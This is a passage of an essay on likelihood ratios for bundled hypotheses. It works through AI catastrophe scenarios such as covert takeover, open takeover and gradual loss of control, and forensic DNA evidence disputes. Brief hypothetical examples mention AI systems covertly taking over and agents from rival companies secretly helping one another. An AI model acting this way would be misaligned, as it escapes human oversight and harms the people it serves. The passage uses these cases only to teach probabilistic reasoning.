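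Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, goes further and puts the probability of ruin from misaligned AI above 90%. He lists many things that have to go right, from the state of the world to the technical work and the internal politics of whichever organisation builds the AI. He concedes that they are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. But he thinks the correlation comes mainly from humanity's competence, which he rates as poor. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite error to Silver's. If we list six independent ways for things to go wrong and give each only a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 74%.

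The bias matters most for weights when it differs between scenarios. Suppose one catastrophe is described in six stages and another in three, and a cautious reader gives every stage 50%. The shorter story gets 89% of their combined weight, although the reader hasn't expressed a preference for either. If both stories had six stages, much of the bias would cancel. Anyone who uses chains to get weights should therefore describe every scenario in about the same detail, which is difficult when takeover has a much longer literature than the others.

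None of this makes multiplying the probabilities wrong. Jeff Kaufman (2016) defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, written after Yudkowsky used one of Kaufman's posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. In that post, which estimated whether future doctors could revive a frozen person, Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, as Yudkowsky demands, and saw only one serious route to success. He also says companies routinely break the process into steps to estimate what share of visitors will become customers, and that this works much better than a single guess. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post reports that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. But companies and tournament forecasters get feedback that soon exposes a bad estimate, which is not available for AI catastrophe.

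### Relying on one's own judgement

A reader could skip the models and state how probable each scenario seems, but Kaufman describes how this can go wrong. Someone might give a 50% chance to "we go to war", and also 50% each to war with Russia and war with China. These numbers are inconsistent unless the two wars would always happen together. His own first estimate for the frozen patient had so many separate entries for "other" problems that they added up to 75%.

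Experiments show that such inconsistencies are common. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be responsible. The full diagram had six named groups of causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems, which received 7.8% on average. Other participants saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes had received 39% in the full version, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of error.

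Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this in 1994. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description usually seems more probable because it brings more possibilities to mind. When asked about the cause of a randomly chosen American's death, Stanford students gave "natural causes" a probability of 58%. But they gave heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

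More detail doesn't always raise the total. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from "disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The unusual examples apparently drew attention away from common causes of death such as heart disease and cancer. Typical examples did not lower the estimate.

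If people judge AI scenarios in the same way, the list they see will influence their weights. A scenario missing from the list would lose most of its weight, because people would move too little of it to "other". That is reason to suspect that even the 20% for "other scenarios" in the 2020 survey was too low. Splitting a scenario into several vivid stories would increase its weight, and illustrating one only with strange examples might reduce it.

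Suppose a reader gives covert takeover 40% of the catastrophe bundle and open takeover and gradual loss of control 30% each. The average probability of the laboratory's report under the bundle is then 0.44. With Reader 1's 0.50 for no catastrophe, the Bayes factor is 0.88, which is slightly reassuring. Now suppose we divide open takeover into several stories, and the reader's total for it grows by the same proportion as the students' total for unnatural deaths did. After we rescale the weights to sum to one, the average is 0.50 and the Bayes factor is 1, so the same report is now neutral, although the reader has learned nothing new about AI.

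Readers can catch some of these errors by judging the same bundle from two different lists and reconciling the answers, as Carlsmith did when he compared his six premises with three. Reader 1 and Reader 2 could each do this carefully and still disagree, because two sets of weights can each be consistent and still be very different. But if a reader's Bayes factor changes from 0.88 to 1 when the list changes, other people learn not to rely on its second decimal place.

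## Does splitting the bundle into scenarios remove the dependence?

None of the ways of choosing weights would lead all careful readers to the same weights. An author can leave the choice to readers by publishing a likelihood for each scenario instead of one Bayes factor for the whole bundle. But each scenario still covers many possibilities, and its likelihood is an average that depends on how the author weights them.

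### A list of likelihoods

The list for the laboratory's report has six entries. Only their proportions matter, so we can replace 0.2, 0.8 and the rest with whole numbers. A reader multiplies each scenario's prior probability by its number, then rescales the products so they sum to 100%.

| Scenario | Published number | Reader 1's prior | Product | Reader 1's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert takeover | 2 | 7% | 14 | 2.9% |
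| Open takeover | 8 | 2% | 16 | 3.3% |
| Gradual loss of control | 4 | 1% | 4 | 0.8% |
| Alignment easy | 1 | 18% | 18 | 3.7% |
| Faults seen and fixed | 7 | 54% | 378 | 78.1% |
| Capabilities stall | 3 | 18% | 54 | 11.2% |

The probabilities of the three catastrophes add up to 7%, as before, but Reader 1 did not have to separate the prior odds from the weights. Reader 2 can use the same six numbers to get 22%. The readers can still disagree about whether a takeover would be covert or open, but the published list does not depend on either reader's view.

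### When two scenarios can share an entry

A shorter list would be easier to publish and discuss. Suppose scenarios S and T belong to the same bundle, with weights s and t, and give the evidence probabilities a and b. By the averaging formula, the likelihood of the merged scenario is

P(E | S or T) = (s × a + t × b) / (s + t)

If a and b are equal, the merged scenario's likelihood is also a, whatever the weights are, so merging loses nothing. If they differ, the merged likelihood moves from a towards b as T's share of the merged scenario grows, so readers who disagree about that share need different entries. Two scenarios can therefore share an entry for all readers only if their likelihoods for this evidence are equal, though readers who agree on the share can merge unequal scenarios too. No two scenarios in the same bundle give the laboratory's report the same probability, so that list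 can't be any shorter and still work for all readers.

The condition applies to one piece of evidence at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open takeover could come from one company's systems or from those of several companies working together. The laboratory's report has a probability of 0.8 either way, so one entry is enough for both. Then researchers discover that agents from rival companies have been secretly helping one another. This discovery has a probability of 0.1 if one company's systems will take over and 0.6 if several companies' systems will. Its probability under the merged scenario is therefore 0.15 for a reader who thinks 90% of open takeovers would involve a single company, and 0.55 for a reader who thinks only 10% would.

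Merging the two cases earlier causes no problem here, because the first report was equally probable in both. It didn't change their relative weights, and a reader who now splits them can use 0.8 as the likelihood for each. If the 0.8 had been an average of unequal likelihoods, someone would have to reassess the first report for each case.

### Evidence that arrives in pieces

A list also makes it easier to combine observations. Yudkowsky recommends thinking in logarithms of odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. If five independent observations each favour a hypothesis by 2:1, each adds the same amount to the log odds, and together they favour it by 32:1.

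This works for simple hypotheses, but a bundle's weights change after each observation, as Ann's did after her first six coin flips. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of a scenario is

new weight = old weight × P(E | Sᵢ) / P(E | B)

After the laboratory's report, Reader 1's weight for covert takeover falls from 70% to 41%, and the weight for open takeover rises from 20% to 47%. On the no-catastrophe side, the weight for "faults seen and fixed" rises from 60% to 84%. Because of these shifts, the second of the four similar reports has a Bayes factor of 0.81 for Reader 1, compared with 0.68 for the first. The combined factor for the two reports is 0.68 × 0.81, or 0.55, whereas squaring 0.68 would give 0.46. For Reader 2, the combined factor is 3.97, whereas squaring 2.54 would give 6.44, so Reader 2's probability of catastrophe should rise from 10% to 31%, not to 42%.

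Bayesian Spectacles' blog post *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part III* points out that however an analyst divides a data set, the logarithms of the Bayes factors for the parts add up to the logarithm for the whole. This is consistent with the failure of squaring, because each later factor has to use the weights as updated on the earlier data. Someone who hears only "0.68" can't work out those updated weights, but someone with the list can multiply the two reports' likelihoods scenario by scenario and apply their original weights once at the end.

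Multiplying the bundles' ratios can even give the wrong direction. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed this with a chess tournament, which Salmon (1975), in *Confirmation and Relevance*, retells. Ten players have equal chances of winning:

| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Senior | 2 men | 3 women |

The hypothesis that a man wins has a prior probability of 50%. News that the winner is local raises it to 60%, because three of the five local players are men. News that the winner is a junior also raises it to 60%. But only one of the three local juniors is a man, so the two pieces of news together should lower the probability to 33%. Each piece has a Bayes factor of 1.5, and multiplying them would give 2.25, but the correct factor for both is 0.5.

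Here the scenarios are the ten players, and "a man wins" is a bundle of five of them. Salmon imagines two scientists who test the same hypothesis in separate laboratories and each get a positive result. They can't conclude from this alone that their combined results favour the hypothesis.

### A scenario can gain while its bundle loses

The laboratory's report raises Reader 1's probability of an open takeover from 2% to 3.3% but lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 7%, because the combined probability of the other two catastrophes falls by more than the probability of an open takeover rises.

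*How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength* (Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans, 2023) gives the exact condition. Evidence that favours one member of a bundle counts against the whole bundle only if it counts against the rest of the bundle and that member's share of the weight is small enough. For Reader 1, the report's probability averages 0.225 across the other two catastrophes and is 0.50 if there is no catastrophe. Reader 1 gives open takeover 20% of the catastrophe bundle's weight, so the report counts against catastrophe. It would do so for any share below about 48%, if the other two catastrophes kept the same proportions to each other.

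Al-Labadi and colleagues give the example of a person drawn at random from a country's population who turns out to support COVID-19 vaccination. This could be evidence both that the person is a university graduate over 20 and that the person is not over 20. That would happen if few people over 20 were graduates and non-graduates over 20 were much less likely to support vaccination.

Some statisticians see this behaviour as a flaw in the Bayes factor. Schervish (1996), in *P Values*, proposes a condition for any measure of support, adapted from work on multiple comparisons. If one hypothesis implies another, the second should have at least as much support as the first. He calls measures that satisfy this condition coherent, and shows that p-values do not satisfy it. Suppose a measurement is 2.18 with a standard error of 1. The p-value is 0.0502 for the claim that the true value is between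 −0.5 and 0.5, but 0.0498 for the wider claim that it is between −0.82 and 0.52. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher would reject the wider claim but not the narrower one that implies it.

Three years later, Lavine and Schervish showed in *Bayes Factors* that Bayes factors have the same flaw. In our example, the report has a Bayes factor of 1.68 for open takeover against everything else, but only 0.68 for catastrophe against no catastrophe. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) quotes their conclusion that a Bayes factor measures how much the odds of a hypothesis change, not its total support.

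The word "support" can mean either. Salmon describes the same ambiguity, which Carnap had noticed, in the word "confirm". To say that experiments have confirmed the theory of relativity may mean that the theory is now nearly certain, or that a particular result made it more probable than before. Schervish's condition is right for the first meaning, since a catastrophe is always at least as probable as an open takeover. It is wrong for the second, as a commenter argues in an online journal club, CTSpedia's *Schervish coherence criterion*. The commenter's example has three possible states, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. An observation that is certain in A and C and impossible in B raises the probability of A from 25% to 33% and lowers that of "A or B" from 50% to 33%. The commenter concludes that any sensible measure of support must count the observation for A and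 against "A or B", which breaks Schervish's condition.

That argument is convincing if "support" means a change in belief, and Al-Labadi and colleagues defend measures of evidence on the same grounds. But Reader 1 would still be wrong to treat a headline about "new evidence of open AI takeover" as evidence of AI catastrophe. People commonly make this inference because open AI takeover implies AI catastrophe.

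*Is the p-value a good measure of evidence?* (2011) notes that posterior odds, which describe total support, do satisfy the condition. But they contain the prior odds, which the advice to share ratios was meant to leave out. The best-member ratio also satisfies the condition, but it can't be used to update a person's odds.

Violating Schervish's condition is harmless for a Bayes factor but not for a set of probabilities. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (Mulder, 2026) shows how a careless split can make the probabilities themselves violate it. Mulder reanalyses an experiment with 152 participants on whether two traits, feminist identification and an awareness of being stereotyped, make people more likely to think that a female job applicant faced discrimination. One analyst gives equal priors to three hypotheses: neither trait matters, both have positive effects with feminist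 identification's being stronger, or anything else. Another gives equal priors to "neither matters" and "at least one matters".

| | First analyst | Second analyst | Both, with priors from one distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait matters | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Both matter, the first more | 12% | – | 1% |
| At least one matters | – | 3% | 38% |

If we believed both analysts, the detailed claim would be four times as probable as the vaguer claim it implies. Mulder compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. He avoids it by deriving all the priors from one distribution over the possible effects, which gives the last column. Splitting one hypothesis then doesn't affect the others, provided the split introduces no new exact values, such as "the two effects are equal". (The example uses one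 particular Bayes factor. With another, the figure for "neither" is 43% in the last column, but it is still the same for both analysts.)

The rule for the AI scenarios is simpler than Mulder's mathematics. When Reader 1 splits open takeover into several versions, those versions have to share its 2%. If each version received additional probability instead, the split would change Reader 1's probability of catastrophe before any evidence arrived.

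### Scenarios that overlap

A list of likelihoods can also mislead if its scenarios are not mutually exclusive. Imagine ten equally probable futures. AI systems take over in futures 1 to 4, and people misuse AI disastrously in futures 1, 2, 5 and 6. Both happen in futures 1 and 2, where a government uses AI to seize absolute power and then loses control of the AI. Now suppose a government puts AI in charge of its police, which happens in futures 1, 2, 7 and 8.

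| | Before the news | After the news | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (1, 2, 3, 4) | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Misuse (1, 2, 5, 6) | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Takeover or misuse (1 to 6) | 60% | 50% | 0.67 |

The news makes takeover more probable and misuse more probable, but makes it less probable that at least one of them will happen. It raises the probability of futures where both happen and rules out those where only one does. A future with both counts towards the probability of each scenario, but only once towards the probability that at least one happens.

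In Carnap's chess example, too, news that a woman won raises the probability that the winner is from out of town from 50% to 60%, and likewise the probability that the winner is a senior, but lowers the probability that the winner is at least one of the two from 70% to 60%. Salmon imagines a medical researcher whose evidence confirms that Jones has viral pneumonia and that he has bacterial pneumonia, but disconfirms that he has pneumonia. Salmon finds this difficult to entertain even as an abstract possibility. It seems less strange because a patient can have both kinds at once, and the researcher's findings may be evidence that Jones has both.

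This reversal cannot happen when the scenarios are mutually exclusive, because their probabilities add. If both rise, the probability that one of them is true must rise too. In the ten futures, we can divide the disasters into "takeover only", "misuse only" and "both", under which the likelihood of the news is 0, 0 and 1. The average of these, 1/3, is below the likelihood of 1/2 in the futures with neither, so we can now see from the list how the news can count against disaster.

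Overlap between scenarios is easy to miss when different people write about each one. From the same news, one researcher may publish a Bayes factor of 1.5 for takeover against no takeover, and another a factor of 1.5 for misuse against no misuse. Both factors can be correct even if the news doesn't support the broader hypothesis of an AI catastrophe.

### A variable nobody listed

Even scenarios that don't overlap may leave out a difference that matters. For example, the probability of seeing a highly capable new model pass its alignment tests depends on whether very capable AI arrives soon (a "short timeline") or only after several decades (a "long timeline").

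| | Probability if catastrophe | Probability if no catastrophe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Long timelines | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

The result counts against catastrophe whether timelines are short or long. But suppose a reader thinks that 80% of catastrophes would come on short timelines, and only 20% of good outcomes would. The averages are then

P(E | catastrophe) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

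P(E | no catastrophe) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

and the Bayes factor is 1.62 in favour of catastrophe. A reader who starts at 10% should end at 15%. Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox. It can happen only if the two bundles have different shares of short timelines. If the shares were the same, the ratio would lie between 0.67 and 0.89.

The 1.62 is correct, but it combines the news that the model exists with the news that it passed its alignment tests. Suppose such a capable model is certain to exist by now if timelines are short, and has a one in three chance of existing if they are long. For this reader, the model's existence has a Bayes factor of 1.86 for catastrophe, because it suggests that timelines are short. Once the reader knows the model exists, passing the tests has a factor of 0.87, and the product is 1.62. A person who heard only "the model passed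 its alignment tests, which is 1.62:1 evidence for catastrophe" might think that passing the tests was the bad news, and even that failing them would have been better.

Publishing all four likelihoods would prevent this, but somebody would first have to notice that timelines matter. Other variables could have the same effect, such as which country builds the first very capable systems or how honestly companies report their test results. Even a list of scenarios with no overlaps and carefully judged entries can fail to account for one of these variables.

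### How far to go on splitting

The likelihoods on the list have the same weakness as the likelihood of "AI catastrophe", on a smaller scale. The laboratory's report had a probability of 0.8 under "open takeover", but that scenario includes takeovers by one company's systems and by many companies' systems, on short timelines and long ones, with secretive laboratories and candid ones. The 0.8 is an average over these cases, using somebody's weights. Dividing the scenario further produces smaller bundles, each with its own average.

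Salmon describes a similar regress in the testing of scientific theories. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem stressed that scientists seldom, if ever, test a hypothesis in isolation. To predict what they should see, they need auxiliary hypotheses, for example about how their instruments work. But if testing those requires further auxiliary hypotheses, there is no obvious end. The likelihood of the laboratory's report under open takeover depends on whether the tests could detect such behaviour and whether the laboratory would admit it. Either may be true or false, so each divides the scenario again.

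A hypothesis about a coin needs no further splitting once it specifies the chance of heads, but no AI scenario that people discuss is that complete.

If we split the bundle until every entry described a whole possible future, as in the example with ten futures, everyone would agree on the likelihoods. Each would be 1 or 0, because the report either appears in a given future or doesn't. But the probability of the report given catastrophe would be the combined weight of the catastrophic futures in which it appears, so all the disagreement would now be about the weights. With a coarse split, the person who publishes the likelihoods makes much of the judgement for everyone. Splitting more finely leaves more of it to readers, who have to weigh more scenarios.

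The number of cases to assess grows quickly. Mulder counts 541 ways to rank the averages of five groups if ties are allowed. Adding ten yes-or-no questions to the six AI scenarios would produce 6,144 entries. Hardly anyone can say whether the report is 50% or 60% likely under one of those entries, and the experiments on car faults suggest that a longer list also distorts people's judgement of the weights.

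A reader can decide which scenarios to split by considering each one's weight in the bundle and how much its likelihood might vary with the details. Suppose Reader 1 suspects that the report's probability under gradual loss of control could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. That scenario has only 10% of the catastrophe bundle's weight, so the Bayes factor would stay between 0.64 and 0.72. Covert takeover has 70% of the weight, so if its likelihood could range from 0.2 to 0.8, as Cotra's story of a hidden operation inside an AI company suggests, the Bayes factor could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.52. Reader 1 should therefore split covert takeover first and can leave gradual loss of control whole.

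Someone who publishes a list for many readers can't rely on Reader 1's weights. Another reader might share Reader 1's weights for the good outcomes but give gradual loss of control 80% of the catastrophe bundle and the two kinds of takeover 10% each. For that reader, the same uncertainty about gradual loss of control would move the Bayes factor between 0.52 and 1.16. They would need to see that scenario divided before knowing whether the report was good or bad news.

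## What happened when forensic scientists reported ratios for bundled hypotheses?

Forensic scientists have long worked the way Salamon and Rayhawk recommend: the expert reports a ratio and other people supply the prior odds. After comparing DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA, for example, a scientist tells the court how much more probable the results are if the suspect left the DNA than if someone else did. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the organisations that advocate this approach.

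"The suspect left the DNA" is close to a simple hypothesis, but "someone else left it" is a bundle covering everyone else who could have. Disputes about how to handle that bundle have lasted for decades.

### The suspect's brother

A DNA profile records which genetic variants (alleles) a person has at certain places in the genome. The match probability is the chance that a particular other person has the same profile. Suppose this is 1 in a billion for a stranger and 1 in 10,000 for the suspect's brother. A match is practically certain if the suspect left the DNA, so the ratio is a billion if the alternative is that a stranger left it, but only 10,000 if the alternative is that the brother did.

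To get a ratio against "someone else", we need the probability that the brother left the DNA if the suspect did not. If it is 1%, the averaging formula gives

P(match | someone else) = 0.01 × 1/10,000 + 0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

and the ratio falls from a billion to about a million.

| Weight of the brother within "someone else" | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion |
| 0.001% | 500 million |
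| 0.1% | 9.9 million |
| 1% | 1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 |

At a weight of 1%, the brother accounts for 99.9% of the average. A better test that made a stranger's match probability a thousand times smaller would hardly change the ratio. DNA-VIEW's *Realistic matching odds*, a page by a maker of DNA software, gives an example where the conventional figure is 110 trillion to one. Giving the brother a weight of 1 in 4,096 reduces it to about 630 million to one. The page calls this weight "completely arbitrary" and says the figure for a random man has become irrelevant.

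In their 2018 guidelines, *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*, Gill, Hicks and colleagues note that relatives matter more as laboratories test more places in the DNA. Each of a man's alleles has at least a 50% chance of also being in his brother's profile, so the two have at least a one in four chance of matching at any one place. Strangers match much less often, so each extra place widens the gap between a brother's chance of matching and a stranger's.

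John Buckleton and Christopher Triggs called for laboratories to report a sibling's match probability whenever they test many places on the DNA and investigators have not excluded a sibling. According to *Must the random man be unrelated?* (Milot, Baechler and Crispino, 2019), their call had little effect. Most experts instead compare the suspect with "an unrelated person". That wording removes the brother from the bundle, so the figure of a billion is correct, but only for a narrower question than whether the suspect or someone else left the DNA.

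Milot and colleagues object to the word "unrelated" because a court may think investigators have cleared the relatives, or that the evidence is worthless if the suspect has a brother. They found that even the scientists who write such reports disagree about what the word means. They prefer "an unknown person", and argue that the usual match probability is still right when the scientist knows nothing about the suspect's relatives. They add that when there are few possible sources, it is especially important to say that relatives are included. If one brother is among 10 million equally likely people, he lowers the ratio by only about 1%. If he is among 10,000, the ratio falls to about 91 million.

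Duncan Taylor and colleagues proposed a "unified" ratio that covers several kinds of relatives, weighted by how common each kind is. The weights have to apply to the match probabilities, because averaging the two ratios themselves, with 1% on the brother's 10,000 and 99% on a billion, would give about 990 million, and the brother would have almost no effect on the result.

The 2018 guidelines keep "unrelated" as the standard wording, but Gill and colleagues recommend considering a relative if the circumstances of the case suggest one. Kelly, Coble and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring likelihood ratios assigned for siblings of the true mixture contributor*, likewise suggest naming a relative as the alternative source in some cases where several people's DNA is mixed. In practice, the brother gets zero weight until someone gives a reason to raise it. This is reasonable if the court knows about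 it, but a juror who hears only "a billion" can't tell whether the brother was given any weight.

### One match among 10,000 profiles

The second dispute is about suspects whom the police find by searching a DNA database. Suppose a million people could have left the DNA at a crime scene, all equally likely. The police search a database with the profiles of 10,000 of them, and exactly one man matches. The match probability is one in a million.

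In 1996, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended dividing the usual ratio by the size of the database. For a database of 10,000 people, that would reduce a ratio of a million to 100. David Balding and Peter Donnelly had argued that a search makes the evidence slightly stronger, because it also rules out everyone in the database who did not match. In 1999, the statistician Anders Stockmarr sided with the committee. Philip Dawid was among the Bayesian statisticians who disagreed, according to *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021).

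The two sides were comparing different hypotheses. Balding and Donnelly compared "this man left the DNA" with "someone else did". If this man left it, the search was bound to find him. If someone else did, this man matched by chance, and the source must be one of the 990,000 people outside the database, since any other source inside it would have matched too.

P(result | this man) = 1

P(result | someone else) = 990,000/999,999 × 1/1,000,000

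The ratio is about 1,010,000. (The result also requires that the other 9,999 people did not match by chance, but this has the same probability on both sides and cancels.)

Stockmarr compared "the source is in the database" with "the source is outside it". If the source is in the database, the chance that it is this man is only 1 in 10,000. If the source is outside it, this man again matched by chance.

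P(result | in the database) = 1/10,000

P(result | outside) = 1/1,000,000

Now the ratio is 100. Each ratio has its own prior odds:

| Hypotheses | Prior odds | Ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| This man, or someone else | 1 : 999,999 | 1,010,000 | 1.01 |
| In the database, or outside | 1 : 99 | 100 | 1.01 |

Both calculations give this man a probability of about 50%. They have to agree, because once the search has ruled out the other 9,999 people, "someone in the database" can only mean this man. Before the search, the first hypothesis had a probability of one in a million and the second 1%, so the evidence had to raise the first much more for both to reach about 50%.

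A court that combines one side's ratio with the other side's prior odds can reach a badly wrong probability. Multiplying 1:999,999 by 100 would give this man a probability of about 0.01%, while multiplying 1:99 by 1,010,000 would give 99.99%.

Stockmarr also objected that nobody could have named "this man" as a hypothesis before the search found him. Sjerps (2008), in *Forensic Statistics*, describes how to formulate hypotheses as an unsolved problem in the foundations of statistics, and gives an example that involves no database search. Two criminals leave two blood traces, and a suspect matches trace A, which has a match probability of one in a million. The ratio for "he left trace A" against "he left neither" is a million. The ratio for "he left one of the traces" against "he left neither" is 500,000, because a man who left one of them had a 50% chance of having left trace A. But before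 the match, he was twice as likely to have left one of the traces as to have left trace A, so the posterior odds are again the same.

*Modeling the forensic two-trace problem with Bayesian networks* (Gittelson, Biedermann and colleagues, 2012) traces this puzzle to a 1987 paper by Ian Evett and shows how the different answers are related. *Forensic identification* (2012) reports that the variety of hypotheses has caused considerable confusion in the literature on database searches.

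### Why Meester and Sjerps want more than a ratio

Ronald Meester and Marjan Sjerps used the two blood traces to resolve the database dispute. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003) argues that likelihood ratios have fundamental difficulties, which people can avoid by concentrating on posterior odds. *Why the effect of prior odds should accompany the likelihood ratio* (2004) concludes that an expert should never report just one number. Several pairs of hypotheses are often reasonable, and each pair has its own ratio, but the posterior odds are the same for all of them. The expert should therefore explain how the ratio would change different prior odds. Meester and Sjerps say this can work even where the law forbids telling the jury that the suspect was in a database.

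A chart can list the posterior probability for each of several priors, and the court decides which line applies. In an example from DNA-VIEW's *"Converting" a likelihood ratio to a probability*, a ratio of 10 million gives a posterior probability of 91% if the prior was one in a million, and 99.99% if it was one in a thousand.

Such a chart changes the prior odds but keeps the ratio fixed, which is not always right for a bundle. Suppose the police think there is a 50% chance that the source is in their database, perhaps because it holds the profiles of past offenders. If everyone in it is equally likely to be the source, the ratio for "in the database" is still 100, and the posterior odds are 100:1. But the ratio for "this man" rises from about 1 million to 2 million, although the DNA and the match probability are the same, because more of the prior probability within "someone else" now belongs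 to people whom the search has ruled out.

The ratio of 100 also depends on prior probabilities. It rises to 1,000 if this man lives near the crime scene and was already ten times as likely as the average person in the database to be the source. *Forensic Identification* (2012), a study of searches for an offender's relatives, notes the same dependence for the hypothesis that a relative is in the database.

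Gill and colleagues report a consensus that courts should hear the ratio for "this man", and suggest that the comparison between the database and everyone outside it suits investigators still without a suspect. *DNA database matches*, a later review of the dispute, agrees that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent, and chooses between them partly by which ratio is closer to the posterior odds. In the example above, the posterior odds are 1.01, so a juror who mistakes the ratio for the odds of guilt is misled much less by 100 than by 1,010,000.

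Even the approved ratio can mislead people who forget the prior odds. British police charged Raymond Easton with burglary after a DNA match reported at 37 million to one. He lived 175 miles from the scene, had advanced Parkinson's disease and could not walk more than 10 metres unaided. Gill and colleagues calculate that if any of about 30 million men could have been the source, the match gave odds of only 37:30 that it was Easton, or about 55%. His illness made that probability much lower.

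They recommend tables of prior and posterior odds as one way to explain a ratio to a court, but note that nobody has used them outside paternity cases. Paternity analysts often go too far. According to Thompson et al., in *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*, many assume even prior odds and report the resulting probability of fatherhood. With a ratio of a million, that probability is 99.9999%, but the analyst chose the even odds, which may not suit the case.

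### Whose ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object to what they call the "hybrid" rule, in which jurors multiply their own prior odds by an expert's ratio. Their objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the hypotheses. The rule also fails when two experts report different ratios for the same evidence, because it gives the juror two posteriors.

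On their account, the expert's statement is itself evidence. The juror should ask how probable it is that this expert would report this number if the suspect was the source, and how probable if he was not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts using some method report a ratio of about 1,000 in 60% of tests where two samples come from the same source and in 2% of tests where they don't. A juror who hears "1,000" should then multiply the odds that the suspect was the source by 30.

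In Lund and Iyer's example, an expert compares glass on a suspect's clothes with a broken window. A juror who doesn't know what ratios the method usually produces should hardly react, even to an extreme one. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to publish how their methods performed in tests with known answers. Even jurors who don't understand the chemistry of glass can understand that examiners made no mistakes in 100 blind tests.

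*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* shows how to calculate a ratio from such tests. The ratio is the share of same-source comparisons in which examiners reach a given decision, divided by the share of different-source comparisons in which they reach it. This replaces the examiner's opinion with a measured frequency, but "different source" is still a bundled hypothesis. If the tests mostly used guns that are easy to tell apart, the ratio would be too high for a case with two very similar guns.

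Lund and Iyer published an earlier version of their argument in 2017, and several leading forensic scientists responded. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, dispute their claim that Bayesian theory does not support passing a ratio from an expert to a decision-maker. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call the argument a straw man. They agree that jurors must form their own ratio and say that nobody has suggested otherwise. The expert explains the number, lawyers cross-examine the expert, and the jury accepts, rejects or adjusts it. Gittelson and colleagues still consider the ratio the most informative summary of the evidence, and worry that the criticism will encourage courts to go back to experts who just declare a match.

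Lund and Iyer answer with quotations, including one from a 1992 work by Robertson and Vignaux that advises experts to tell the court that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Bernard Robertson also co-wrote the reply that says nobody recommends this. Lund and Iyer are therefore right that some experts have recommended the hybrid rule, though the two sides now seem to agree that jurors shouldn't follow it blindly.

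In their 2017 paper, they also pointed out that a ratio for a bundle depends on which scenarios the decision-maker considers and how much weight each one has, and that the expert knows neither. Gittelson and colleagues reply that the expert should settle the scenarios and the relevant population in discussion with the prosecution and the defence. This works well for choosing the scenarios but less well for setting their weights, because two jurors can agree that the brother is a possible source and still disagree about whether to give him a weight of 0.1% or 10%.

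### What experts have to disclose

Gill and colleagues write that there are no true likelihood ratios, because every ratio depends on choices that another competent scientist might make differently. Their guidelines ask experts to state:

- the hypotheses they compared, which they should choose before comparing the suspect's profile with the trace;
- the case information, data and statistical model they used;
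- the population that the alternative source might come from, and any family relationships they assumed;
- how many people they think contributed to a mixed sample, and why;
- that they assumed the laboratory made no errors.

The last assumption matters for the same reason the brother does. "Someone else left the DNA" includes cases in which contamination produced a false match. If the probability of such a false match is 1 in 100,000, a ratio of a billion falls to about 100,000.

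The number of contributors is another hidden bundle. An expert who settles on three people gives that number a weight of 1 and every other number a weight of 0. Gill and colleagues call spreading the weight over several numbers an ideal solution, but this requires prior probabilities.

They also warn against evaluating two suspects as a package. In their example, the police accuse Smith and Doe, and the victim's body carries a mixture of DNA. The ratio for both men having contributed, rather than neither, is about 10 million. When the scientist evaluates the men separately, the results favour Smith having contributed by a factor of about 10 million but count against Doe having contributed by a factor of about 100. Reporting only the ratio for both men would have made the evidence against Smith look like evidence against Doe.

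The two hypotheses don't have to cover every possibility under these guidelines, as long as they reflect the positions of the two sides. That is practical in a trial, but Lund and Iyer point out that a juror who wants a posterior probability must include every hypothesis they consider possible. The guidelines also don't call for a table showing how the ratio changes with the weights inside a bundle. Hallema (2025) comes closer in *Forensic Evidence Interpretation Using Likelihood Ratios*, a thesis written at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which recommends disclosing any priors used and giving decision-makers tables of ratios. Hallema found that scientists sometimes can't calculate a ratio without priors, that assuming equal priors can be misleading, and that a second suspect can drastically change the value of the evidence against the first.

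### What carries over to AI

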